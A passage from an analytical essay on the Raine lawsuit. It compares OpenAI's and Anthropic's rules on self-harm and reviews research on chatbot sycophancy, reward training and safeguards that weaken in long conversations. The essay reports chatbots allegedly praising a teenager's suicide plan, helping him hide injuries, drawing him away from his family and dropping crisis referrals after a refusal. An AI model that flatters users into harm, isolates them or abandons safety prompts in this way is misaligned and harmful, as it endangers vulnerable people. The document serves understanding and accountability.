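In another new example, a user mentions losing a job and being unable to pay the rent, then asks where to buy an ordinary item that could be used for self-harm. OpenAI approves a reply that expresses concern and mentions a crisis line. It marks a reply that simply names some shops as a violation, although a model that assumed the best of every user would answer that way.

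The section most relevant to Adam is called "Respect real-world ties". It forbids any relationship with a user that weakens the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". In one prohibited sample reply, the assistant tells a user not to worry about other people, because it sees the user "like they never could". This closely resembles ChatGPT's alleged claim that it knew Adam better than his brother did. OpenAI published the example two months after the Raines sued, but the resemblance does not prove that OpenAI had Adam's chats in mind.

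OpenAI's February 2025 rules on self-harm and mental health made no distinction between a 16-year-old and an adult. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 on 18 December 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. With these users, the assistant should refuse to take part in self-harm or in "any efforts to conceal harm", and should encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults where there is a credible risk. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* adds that the model should take extra care with requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour, and that the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. If the complaint is accurate, ChatGPT's advice on how to cover an injury would plainly break the rule on concealment.

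These principles also weigh safety against the user's freedom. They put a teenager's safety first even when it conflicts with the chatbot's other goals, according to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*. To apply them, OpenAI has to identify which users are teenagers. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company places users in a separate version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

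The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that, under the revision of 18 August 2026, the model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or "call itself a friend" when talking to minors. In the amended complaint, the reply about Adam's brother ends with "Still your friend." OpenAI also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Its notes on the December and August revisions mention no change to the instruction to stay in the conversation.

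### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, relies more on the model's judgment. Under the constitution it published in January 2026, Claude should respect people's choices about their own lives and care about their long-term wellbeing. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while helping them find support elsewhere. Users can have Claude stop suggesting professional help, but only if there are no signs of risk. Businesses that build on Claude cannot stop it from directing people to emergency services when a life is in danger.

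OpenAI's version of February 2025 also let users set aside the gentler parts of its mental health guidance, and relied on the higher-ranking ban to cover the dangerous cases. Anthropic attaches the safety condition to the permission, so the condition is harder to overlook. Its constitution also has a weakness, because Anthropic wants Claude to lean towards a person's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the person who chooses it. This is reasonable for mountaineering, but suicide is also legal in the United States, and a suicidal user may insist that it concerns nobody else. Claude therefore has to recognise that the provisions on risk to life should govern the case.

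### One message under each text

Suppose a user writes, "I'm so tired. Nothing is ever going to get better." He doesn't mention death or a plan, and he doesn't ask for anything.

| Text | What it requires |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2022 | Nothing specific, because he has requested no content. On the Raines' reading, a refusal. |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Let him feel heard, encourage him to seek support and stay in the conversation. Give crisis resources "when applicable". |
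| OpenAI, February 2025 | Acknowledge the feeling, avoid unrealistic reassurance and never leave. Suggest outside support "when appropriate". |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | The same, but without endorsing an ungrounded belief or weakening his ties to other people. |
| OpenAI, since December 2025, if he is under 18 | In addition, encourage him to involve a parent or another trusted adult if the risk is credible. |
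| Anthropic, January 2026 | Support him and help him find other support. Direct him to emergency services if his life is at risk. |

Many kind people would write to a friend, "That sounds exhausting, and it makes sense that you can't see things improving. Do you want to tell me more?" The same reply from a model would probably have satisfied the February 2025 guidance, because the model could decide that it was too early to suggest outside help. It is less clear that the reply would satisfy the October version, because "it makes sense" may endorse the belief that things won't improve as well as the feeling.

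OpenAI's texts impose stricter duties when self-harm comes up, when danger is imminent or when a risk is credible. This message does not show whether any of those conditions is met. The quickest way to find out is to ask the user whether he is thinking about suicide, but none of OpenAI's mental health guidance from 2022 to October 2025 requires the model to ask. A model could therefore follow the guidance without ever establishing that the stricter duties applied.

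### Silent, in conflict, or clear and not followed

The rules were clearer about some of the alleged replies than others. The gravest allegations are that ChatGPT answered questions about methods and praised Adam's plan, and the rules clearly prohibited both. OpenAI had banned encouraging or enabling self-harm at the highest level in both versions it published before the spring of 2025. If the allegations are true, the model was already breaking this rule, so a stricter one would have made little difference. Fixing that requires training, testing and safeguards that do not depend on the model's judgment.

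The rules gave the models much less guidance on secrecy and isolation. A general duty to encourage outside support applied, but OpenAI had no specific rule against drawing a user away from his family until October 2025, and none on helping a minor to conceal harm until that December, so writing one was a sensible first step. The instructions did conflict on hopeless beliefs, since the model was supposed to protect the user without challenging his conclusions. OpenAI has since put safety first for teenagers. For adults, it now distinguishes feelings from ungrounded beliefs, which helps only if the model treats despair as a belief that could be wrong.

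The charge that OpenAI dismantled its protections is therefore too strong. The company had a respectable reason for giving up the cold refusal, though it gave none for loosening its wording on referrals. It kept its ban on helping users harm themselves. This complicates the Raines' case, because they have sued over ChatGPT's design, and American law generally treats a product that departs from its maker's intended design as having a manufacturing defect. If ChatGPT was breaking OpenAI's rules, the Raines will need to show that the way the company built it made such breaches likely.

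## Why trained chatbots tend to agree with users

A company can forbid a reply in its rules and still train a model in a way that makes the reply more likely, because the model's behavior comes from training and not from looking up rules before it answers. Researchers have most often traced sycophancy to the stage called preference training.

### From ratings to habits

Before that stage, developers train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. They then train it to imitate sample conversations with good replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model can now answer like an assistant, but its possible replies to any given message vary widely in quality, and preference training changes how likely each one is.

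The developer has the chatbot write two or more replies to each of many prompts, and people mark the reply they prefer. People cannot judge every reply during training, so engineers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies people would prefer. The chatbot then writes many new replies, and the reward model scores them. After each round, the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

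Engineers usually turn comparisons into rewards with the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two replies, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where e is about 2.718. Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Engineers look for the rewards that best match the choices people actually made. Nothing in the formula records why they made them, so a reply that won because it was flattering gains as much reward as one that won because it was correct.

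*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates how preference training changes a model's replies. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of this training. In the paper's idealised version, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(β × reward), then rescales the results to add up to one. The number β measures how strongly training favours replies with higher rewards. Suppose a model is equally likely to agree or object, and agreeing has a reward one point higher because raters prefer the agreeing reply roughly three times in four. With β at 1, the trained model agrees 73% of the time, and with β at 3, about 95%.

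### Where agreement earns reward

Suppose the accountant asks a chatbot what it thinks of her plan to open a bakery. It could call the plan exciting and list the first steps, or it could point out that three bakeries have closed in her town and ask how long her savings would last. An expert gives the agreeing reply 0.6 for quality and the challenging reply 0.7. Users enjoy good news, so they give the agreeing reply 0.9 for approval and the challenging one 0.5. The developer defines the reward as quality plus w times approval, where w is the weight on approval.

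| Weight on approval (w) | Agreeing reply | Challenging reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The agreeing reply scores higher when 0.6 + 0.9w is greater than 0.7 + 0.5w, which happens once w exceeds 0.25. A company can therefore train a chatbot to flatter people without deciding to, just by raising the weight w from 0.2 to 0.3, perhaps for the good reason that users' opinions ought to count.

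The preceding numbers are invented, but Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They used factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The corrections had the higher average reward on most prompts, but the agreeing replies did on roughly 30 to 40%. When the researchers sampled several replies and kept the top-scoring one, agreement increased on those prompts and decreased on the others.

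Their mathematics also shows that the effect almost vanishes when a model is already confident of its answer, whatever the user believes. This is more reassuring for a question about the capital of France than for one about whether a user's family would miss him, because the model's only facts about his family come from him.

Human raters may be less to blame than this suggests. In work for Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They calculated how often raters chose the more agreeable reply, minus how often raters chose the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in a collection from Anthropic, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathered ratings in five countries. The margin was often largest where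 the user was right and deserved agreement.

Invalid claims about morality or users' dealings with other people were a worrying exception. For these, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this rewards agreement more than independent rating does, because a person who holds a mistaken belief will probably prefer a reply that shares it. The two datasets differ in other ways too, so the contrast does not prove the conjecture. If the conjecture is right, a thumbs-up button is a risky source of training data, because the people who press it are always rating replies to their own messages.

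Developers can also have a model rate replies against written criteria, but well-intentioned criteria can still encourage inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write criteria for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small model under each set of criteria and another under its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria emphasised the quality and 36.9% when they suppressed it. For supportiveness, the gap was about six points. The researchers had picked qualities likely to produce this result, and randomly chosen ones had mixed effects. The experiment therefore shows that criteria meant to encourage kindness can teach a model to agree, but not how often this happens in commercial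 training.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, dispute the usual emphasis on preference training. They tested three families of small models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. On a test of how far models protect a user's self-image, for example, one family scored 47.5% after learning from raw text, 74.5% after imitating sample conversations and 73.7% after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

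Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. Commercial models that had already been through preference training also wrote many of the sample conversations, so the small models may have learned to agree from preference training indirectly. Their result still makes it unsafe to assume that any given agreeable reply came from users' ratings. It doesn't necessarily help a chatbot maker in court, since the maker chooses the sample conversations as well as the reward.

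### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one case in which changes to training, including a new reward signal, made a widely used model more agreeable. On Thursday 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind most ChatGPT conversations, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

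The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In terms of the bakery example, the weight on approval was now too large relative to everything else, though OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

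Several kinds of test missed the problem. The update did well on standard sets of test questions. OpenAI also released it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the old version. The users who had the update seemed to like it. OpenAI should have given that result little weight, because measuring approval cannot reveal that a model has learned to seek approval too well. The company's safety tests included questions about suicide, but the tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of its release tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o "for a while".

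Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded well to it, and later said this was "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the user data looked good.

The episode cannot explain what ChatGPT wrote to Adam Raine, who died 13 days before the release began. In his last weeks, he probably used a version closer to the one that OpenAI later restored and described as more balanced. If the complaint is accurate, a model that OpenAI considered acceptable could still praise a plan for suicide, which is a more serious problem than one bad update.

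OpenAI's statements also leave unclear whether earlier versions had learned from users' ratings. In its detailed account, the company describes the thumbs-up data as an addition in the April update. In its first statement, partly reproduced in the community forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it describes such ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models. Internal training records could show which description fits the model Adam used, and would give a court better evidence of that model's design than the April update can.

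### The pull of a character

Staying in character is a further reason companion chatbots go along with the user. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes role-play companions as systems that must keep to a character's goals and beliefs throughout a conversation. Each reply therefore has to suit the character as well as the user's message. Developers can keep a model in character with more training, or by putting a character description and sample dialogue in its instructions, as Character.AI does.

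The user also helps write the story. If he writes that it is midnight and he and the character are alone in a castle, a model that continues the scene has to accept those details. It accepts his despair, or his belief that the character is waiting for him, in much the same way. This can happen even if preference training did not favour agreement. A model that corrects every factual mistake when acting as an assistant may still accept a dangerous premise when it is part of a plot.

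Role-play does not always increase agreement. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave 13 small models 275 characters to play and 4,950 opinions to respond to. Nine of the models agreed with the user more often when their character was more agreeable. But most models agreed less often when playing a character than when they had none. One version of Llama agreed 36% of the time without a character and about 5% on average with one. The opinions concerned ethics, politics and personal choices, so the study did not test whether a model will break character in a romantic role-play. The results suggest that the danger depends on which character a company offers and to whom, and a romantic partner is a poor choice for a 14-year-old.

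Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared companion apps with general assistants in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. The team, from a Singapore government agency and the research organisation FAR.AI, had a language model play six suicidal people of different ages in 960 conversations with public chatbots. Another model counted harmful behaviours, such as validating harmful beliefs or displacing human contact. Companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, and general assistants averaged 5.0.

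The assistants' individual averages varied widely. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged 12.0, about as many as the best of the companions, while GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. A product that isn't sold as a companion can evidently be as harmful as one. Nearly half of the conversations with GPT-5.5 and Claude still contained at least one harmful behaviour. Six experts reviewed the definitions of these behaviours, but separately from the model's labelling, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact counts.

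### How often models side with users

The clearest comparison between models and people outside role-play is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, more than 11,000 prompts in which people described something they had done or might do. On average, the models endorsed the user's action 49% more often than people did.

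Two thousand of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers also tested the models on 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Among replies that took a clear position, 47% endorsed the action.

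Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults to test the effects of such endorsement. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. Those who talked to the agreeing chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A company that trains on ratings like these will reward the chatbot that gave the worse advice.

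None of the participants in the comparison talked to a neutral chatbot, so disapproval could account for some of the difference. A later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), included a neutral version.

More recent models still give in to users who press for agreement. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight of them in conversations of five user messages and five replies, with a simulated user pressing for agreement. On the 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy, Grok 4.6 failed 26.2% of the time, GPT-6-Astra 27.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.4%. These figures overstate how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately kept scenarios that another model had failed. Even so, the problem does not appear to have ended when OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update.

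Grok's results suggest that a test for sycophancy is a poor substitute for a test of crisis conversations. Grok 4.6 yielded least often to the simulated users, yet a slightly older version was among the most harmful chatbots in the Singapore study. Both results could be true, because a chatbot can readily contradict users without taking care to keep them safe. The evidence is weak, though, because the versions and tests differ.

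### The case for warmth

Developers could train chatbots to contradict people more, but users would lose something valuable. The preference data partly supports validation, since raters often favoured agreement when it was right. Deng and colleagues followed 102 adults who used role-play companions for a week and found that vulnerable users felt some relief while using them, although depression later worsened in some.

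Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy can overcorrect. When Pulipaka and colleagues told models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6-Astra. But in a separate set of scenarios, the models more often ignored or misrepresented what users had said about their feelings. This failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini and from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6-Astra. An instruction that asked for both honesty and warmth avoided most of this increase. It reduced GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy to 8.2% without making it colder, though the researchers had tuned the wording to their own test.

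Work by Cheng and colleagues also suggests that a chatbot can be kind without giving in. They varied both the tone and the content of the replies, and found that endorsement changed how far people felt in the right, while a friendly, humanlike tone made no significant difference. Training a chatbot to be kind may still make it more likely to give in. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of romantic advice, reports that Ibrahim and colleagues observed more sycophancy in models trained to be warm and empathic. A developer who wants a gentle chatbot therefore has to check that it can still disagree.

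### How far the evidence reaches suicidal users

None of these experiments involved people known to be suicidal, and no ethics committee would allow researchers to randomly assign such people to a chatbot that agreed with them. Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels among adults with an average age of 38. Self-harm was one of 20 categories in their set of harmful actions, and the 47% average does not show how models handled it in particular. Deng and colleagues excluded people with serious mental health conditions. The Singapore study is closest to the lawsuits, but its users were simulated, so it can show that a reply was dangerous but not how it would have affected a real person.

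Tests may also understate the risk. *SyPS* (2026) points out that real users often express distress or a wish for validation, while many tests use a single neutral wording. Real conversations better show how chatbots respond to such users, but are harder to generalise from. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, but the logs came from people whose conversations had already gone badly, so they cannot show how common such conversations are.

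Agreement and flattery, which most of these studies measure together, can also conflict when a user is in despair. A person in a quarrel usually wants to hear that he was right, so agreeing with him also flatters him. But when a person says he is a burden to everyone, flattering him means disagreeing with him. A model that has learned mainly to please might tell him that he matters, while one that has learned mainly to accept a user's premises might help him explain why he doesn't. Research on quarrels cannot predict which response a model will give.

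ChatGPT allegedly tried to steer Adam away from his family, which is even harder to explain as agreement. Training on approval could in principle produce this behavior, because it rewards whatever users rate highly, and a lonely user might well give a high rating to a reply that says only the chatbot understands him. "You're not invisible to me" would fit that explanation, but none of these studies tested whether training on users' ratings leads a model to write such replies.

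## How long conversations and heavy use weaken safeguards

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later gives an answer its safeguards should have prevented. This decline during a conversation is a separate problem from the effect of preference training, which may make a chatbot too agreeable from the first message.

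The Raines' lawyers, Edelson and colleagues, treat the statement as an admission that OpenAI had concealed a known flaw. OpenAI said only that it had learned of the problem "over time", which doesn't establish whether it knew before Adam Raine died in April. Its internal test results might show whether it did.

### Why a safeguard might weaken

OpenAI wrote that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. This is misleading if taken literally, because the model does not change during a chat. Only the text it responds to gets longer, and a user who opens a new, empty chat gets the original behaviour back. The cause must therefore be the accumulated text or how well the company prepared its safeguards for it.

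The simplest explanation is that developers train and test for safety mostly on short exchanges. A model trained to refuse a dangerous opening request may have had little training in refusing the same request after 200 friendly messages. OpenAI did not say how long its training conversations were, but Edelson and colleagues found indirect evidence in the system card for GPT-5, the technical report that OpenAI published with that model in August 2025. By their account, GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent one prompt at a time, and 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The second test may also have contained harder requests, so the gap could overstate the effect of length. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test that uses simulated teenagers, also cites a finding that chatbots may detect suicidal thoughts less accurately as a conversation gets deeper.

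A model also tends to continue the patterns in the text it is given. Late in a long chat, most of that text is the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. If those replies have been tender for weeks and have accepted the user's view of his family, the next one is likely to do the same. A user's persistence can have a similar effect. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) reports that when a user keeps raising alternative explanations in a medical conversation, models become less committed to their first answer and worse at recognising the right one. A suicidal user who keeps replying that nobody can help may, without meaning to, make a model less committed to good advice in the same way.

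ChatGPT's memory feature can carry the pattern into later chats by saving details that a user mentions and supplying them to the model. According to Edelson and colleagues, OpenAI turned it on by default and Adam left it on. Without it, each new chat would have started with no record of his closeness to ChatGPT or his suicide attempts. Memory can therefore weaken safeguards by preserving an intimate tone or strengthen them by preserving a warning. The lawyers contend that it only weakened them in Adam's case. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to make a disclosure in one chat affect the model's replies in another.

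A safeguard can fail without weakening if a user's requests escalate gradually. If the accountant with the bakery plan asked on her first day for help spending her whole pension on ovens, a chatbot might well object. But if she reached the same request over a month of questions, each going slightly further than the last, no single question would stand out. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) describes this problem in psychosis, where every reply may look harmless although the whole conversation shows a person losing touch with reality. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) argues that patients may similarly come to depend on a chatbot through long reassurance, with no obvious violation at any point. A system that checks one message at a time would miss both problems. A later OpenAI update, announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026),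 focused on risk that emerges over time.

### The arithmetic of many replies

Heavy use would increase a user's risk even if safeguards never weakened. Suppose that each reply has a 1% chance of being a dangerous failure, whatever came before it. The chance that a reply is safe is 0.99, and the chance that 300 in a row are safe is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 0.05. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

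1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or 95%. Three hundred replies is roughly one day of Adam's use in April 2025, if the lawyers' figures are right.

| Number of replies | At least one failure, if 1 in 1,000 fails | At least one failure, if 1 in 100 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 95% | almost 100% |

Making a chatbot ten times safer would reduce the risk for that day from 95% to 26%, but the user's cumulative risk would reach 95% again after ten such days.

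Real failures cluster rather than occurring independently, because some conversations are much more dangerous than others. Suppose a chatbot never fails in nine conversations out of ten, but fails in 10% of its replies in the tenth. The average failure rate is still 1%, but in conversations of 300 replies, only about one user in ten sees any failures, and that user sees about 30. The 1% average would greatly understate the danger to that user, who is probably also the one most vulnerable to harm.

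One failure can also lead to the next, because a bad reply becomes part of the text that the model continues. If the chance of failure is normally 1% but rises to 50% right after a failed reply, the chance of at least one failure in 300 replies is still 95%, but the expected number of failures rises from three to almost six, and they come in runs. For a user in despair, several consecutive replies that accept his plan are likely to be worse than the same number scattered among good ones.

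### What longer tests have found

The strongest evidence that length itself weakens safeguards comes from Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*. They replayed 589 stretches of real conversation, from 18 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, to newer models. The models answered every user message in turn, and another model judged the answers. For GPT-5.4, they repeated the test with more of the original conversation placed before each stretch. When users had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies with no earlier messages added and 41.1% with 350 added.

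Moore and colleagues also checked whether the model was simply repeating behaviour from its earlier replies. After they accounted for how often those replies had shown the same behaviour, every extra 100 messages still made the model about four percentage points less likely to discourage harm. It also became about four points more likely to write something delusional and six points more likely to express affection or a special bond. Sycophancy did not clearly change in this test, which suggests that reducing flattery would not by itself solve the problem.

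The size of the effect is uncertain. Few conversations had 350 earlier messages to add, so the short and long versions did not cover quite the same material, and the self-harm histories came from only six people. GPT-4o wrote most of the earlier replies, and GPT-5.4 might never have let a conversation reach the same point. Even with the long history, GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-4o, which failed to discourage self-harm 70% of the time with no earlier messages added.

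Simulated users allow a more systematic comparison. For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed. They tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. The chatbots' concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, steeply with simulated mania and psychosis and more gradually with depression. It rose earliest when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or to glorify an extreme state. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors, except for xAI's Grok.

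Part of that increase comes from the study's design. The simulated user was trying to provoke a failure and stopped once it judged that it had one, so a conversation that went badly would tend to end on its worst reply. The researchers could reduce the risk by intervening when a conversation first began to escalate. If gradual drift is the problem, an early correction may be worth more than a refusal hundreds of messages later.

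Safeguards sometimes fail almost immediately. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations that September. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Every chatbot initially recommended help, nearly always in its first reply, but eight stopped after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations.

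Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through an average of only 0.01 refusals, compared with 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, answered one refusal with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." After Adam's second suicide attempt, ChatGPT allegedly told him that it was not going anywhere. Across the 17 chatbots, those that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner, and in OpenAI's two model lines persistence fell by about half.

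A chatbot that gives up on the referral defers to the user's wish to keep the matter inside the chat. But the most persistent chatbot was not necessarily the best. The Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply to a refusal, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly ever asked once the subject had changed. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 2% asked what was stopping him. A friend who wanted him to see a doctor would probably ask that early on, because the answer might be money, shame or a bad experience with his last doctor. The test used the models without the extra instructions and filters that companies add to their apps, so ordinary users may see different behaviour.

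*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) likewise collected real ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply was acceptable and a later one was not. A test that scores only the first reply would pass all of these chatbots. Most longer tests are still much shorter than the conversations of heavy users. The Singapore study of companion apps by Liao and colleagues used 20 turns. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) limited conversations to 20 turns or 4,000 words to keep the work manageable for the clinicians who rated them. If a chatbot fails once in 100 replies, a test of 20 replies will miss the failure about four times out of five. OpenAI has since reported a score above 95% in long conversations for an updated GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

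### Logs from people who were harmed

Records of real use can cover months, longer than any test yet does. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, the study that supplied the conversations for *DelusionEval*, examined 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The researchers had a language model label every message, then checked by hand the ones it had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69 of them.

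The chatbots acknowledged the person's painful feelings after 66.2% of these messages. They discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help after 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. Because of who supplied the logs, the last figure can't be used to estimate how often chatbots do this in general. But the logs confirm that some chatbots have encouraged or facilitated self-harm with real users, as the Raines allege ChatGPT did with their son.

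The median conversation in these logs had only 14 messages, but a few very long ones raised the average to about 82 and account for much of the material. People came back for hundreds of mostly short conversations, so a safeguard that looked only for very long sessions would have missed a good deal of this use. Some participants in effect built their own memory feature, using rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next.

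After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. After the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was over 50% longer. The romantic messages may have kept people talking, but it is equally possible that people who were already attached both expressed romantic interest and stayed longer. The researchers leave both explanations open. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages.

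### Adam Raine's use, and whether OpenAI designed for it

Edelson and colleagues allege that by March 2025 Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often until after two in the morning. Two thirds of his conversations touched on mental health. Eventually he and ChatGPT exchanged over 650 messages a day. This is consistent with the lawyers' allegation of 300 or more chats a day in April, if they count a message and its reply as one chat. OpenAI has the records and could correct the figures if they are wrong.

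The lawyers also report a tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language between January and April. Total use grew by about as much, so dangerous messages may not have become a much larger share of what Adam wrote, but ChatGPT had many more chances to answer one badly. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because by the lawyers' account ChatGPT had already endorsed his bleak view of life in the autumn, long before his use peaked.

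The Raines also argue that OpenAI built ChatGPT to produce this kind of use. Their lawyers say its memory let it tailor replies to Adam's beliefs and tastes, until it seemed to understand him better than any person could. They say its human-like warmth, including phrases such as "I'm here for you", made it hard to distinguish software from a friend who cares. They also object that it often ended replies about suicide with an invitation to talk more. In their view, these design choices put session length above user safety and caused the growth in Adam's messages.

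Long use is weak evidence of that intention. People spend whole nights on novels and chess, and a distressed teenager may talk for hours to anything that responds. Each feature also has an innocent purpose. Memory saves a student from explaining his course every day, and a counsellor might well end a session by inviting the student to talk more if he wants to. Such an invitation becomes suspicious when the chatbot offers itself in place of other people.

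The lawyers quote OpenAI as admitting that GPT-4o became "overly supportive but disingenuous" because the company had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But OpenAI was explaining its April update, which came too late to affect Adam.

OpenAI denies trying to hold people's attention. When it introduced break reminders, it said that "less time in the product is a sign it worked", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT*. But The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. The phrase is damaging because a company that sees a user's friends as rivals has a reason to want the user to see less of them. Still, a strategy paper describes an ambition, and a court would need evidence that engineers acted on it. The best evidence would be the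 measurements OpenAI used to choose between versions of the model. If staff preferred a version because people talked to it for longer, the Raines' claim would be much stronger.

Megan Garcia's similar accusation against Character.AI never reached a trial.

### Whether heavy use causes loneliness and dependence

Heavy use could harm people whether or not a company wanted it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI looked for such effects. They asked 981 people (average age 40) to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life.

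The researchers randomly assigned participants a form of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of subject (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice). They had registered these comparisons in advance, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper. The effects were small. People assigned personal subjects ended up 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from one to four, and slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own. Those who used the expressive voice were 0.11 points less dependent, on a five-point scale, than those who typed.

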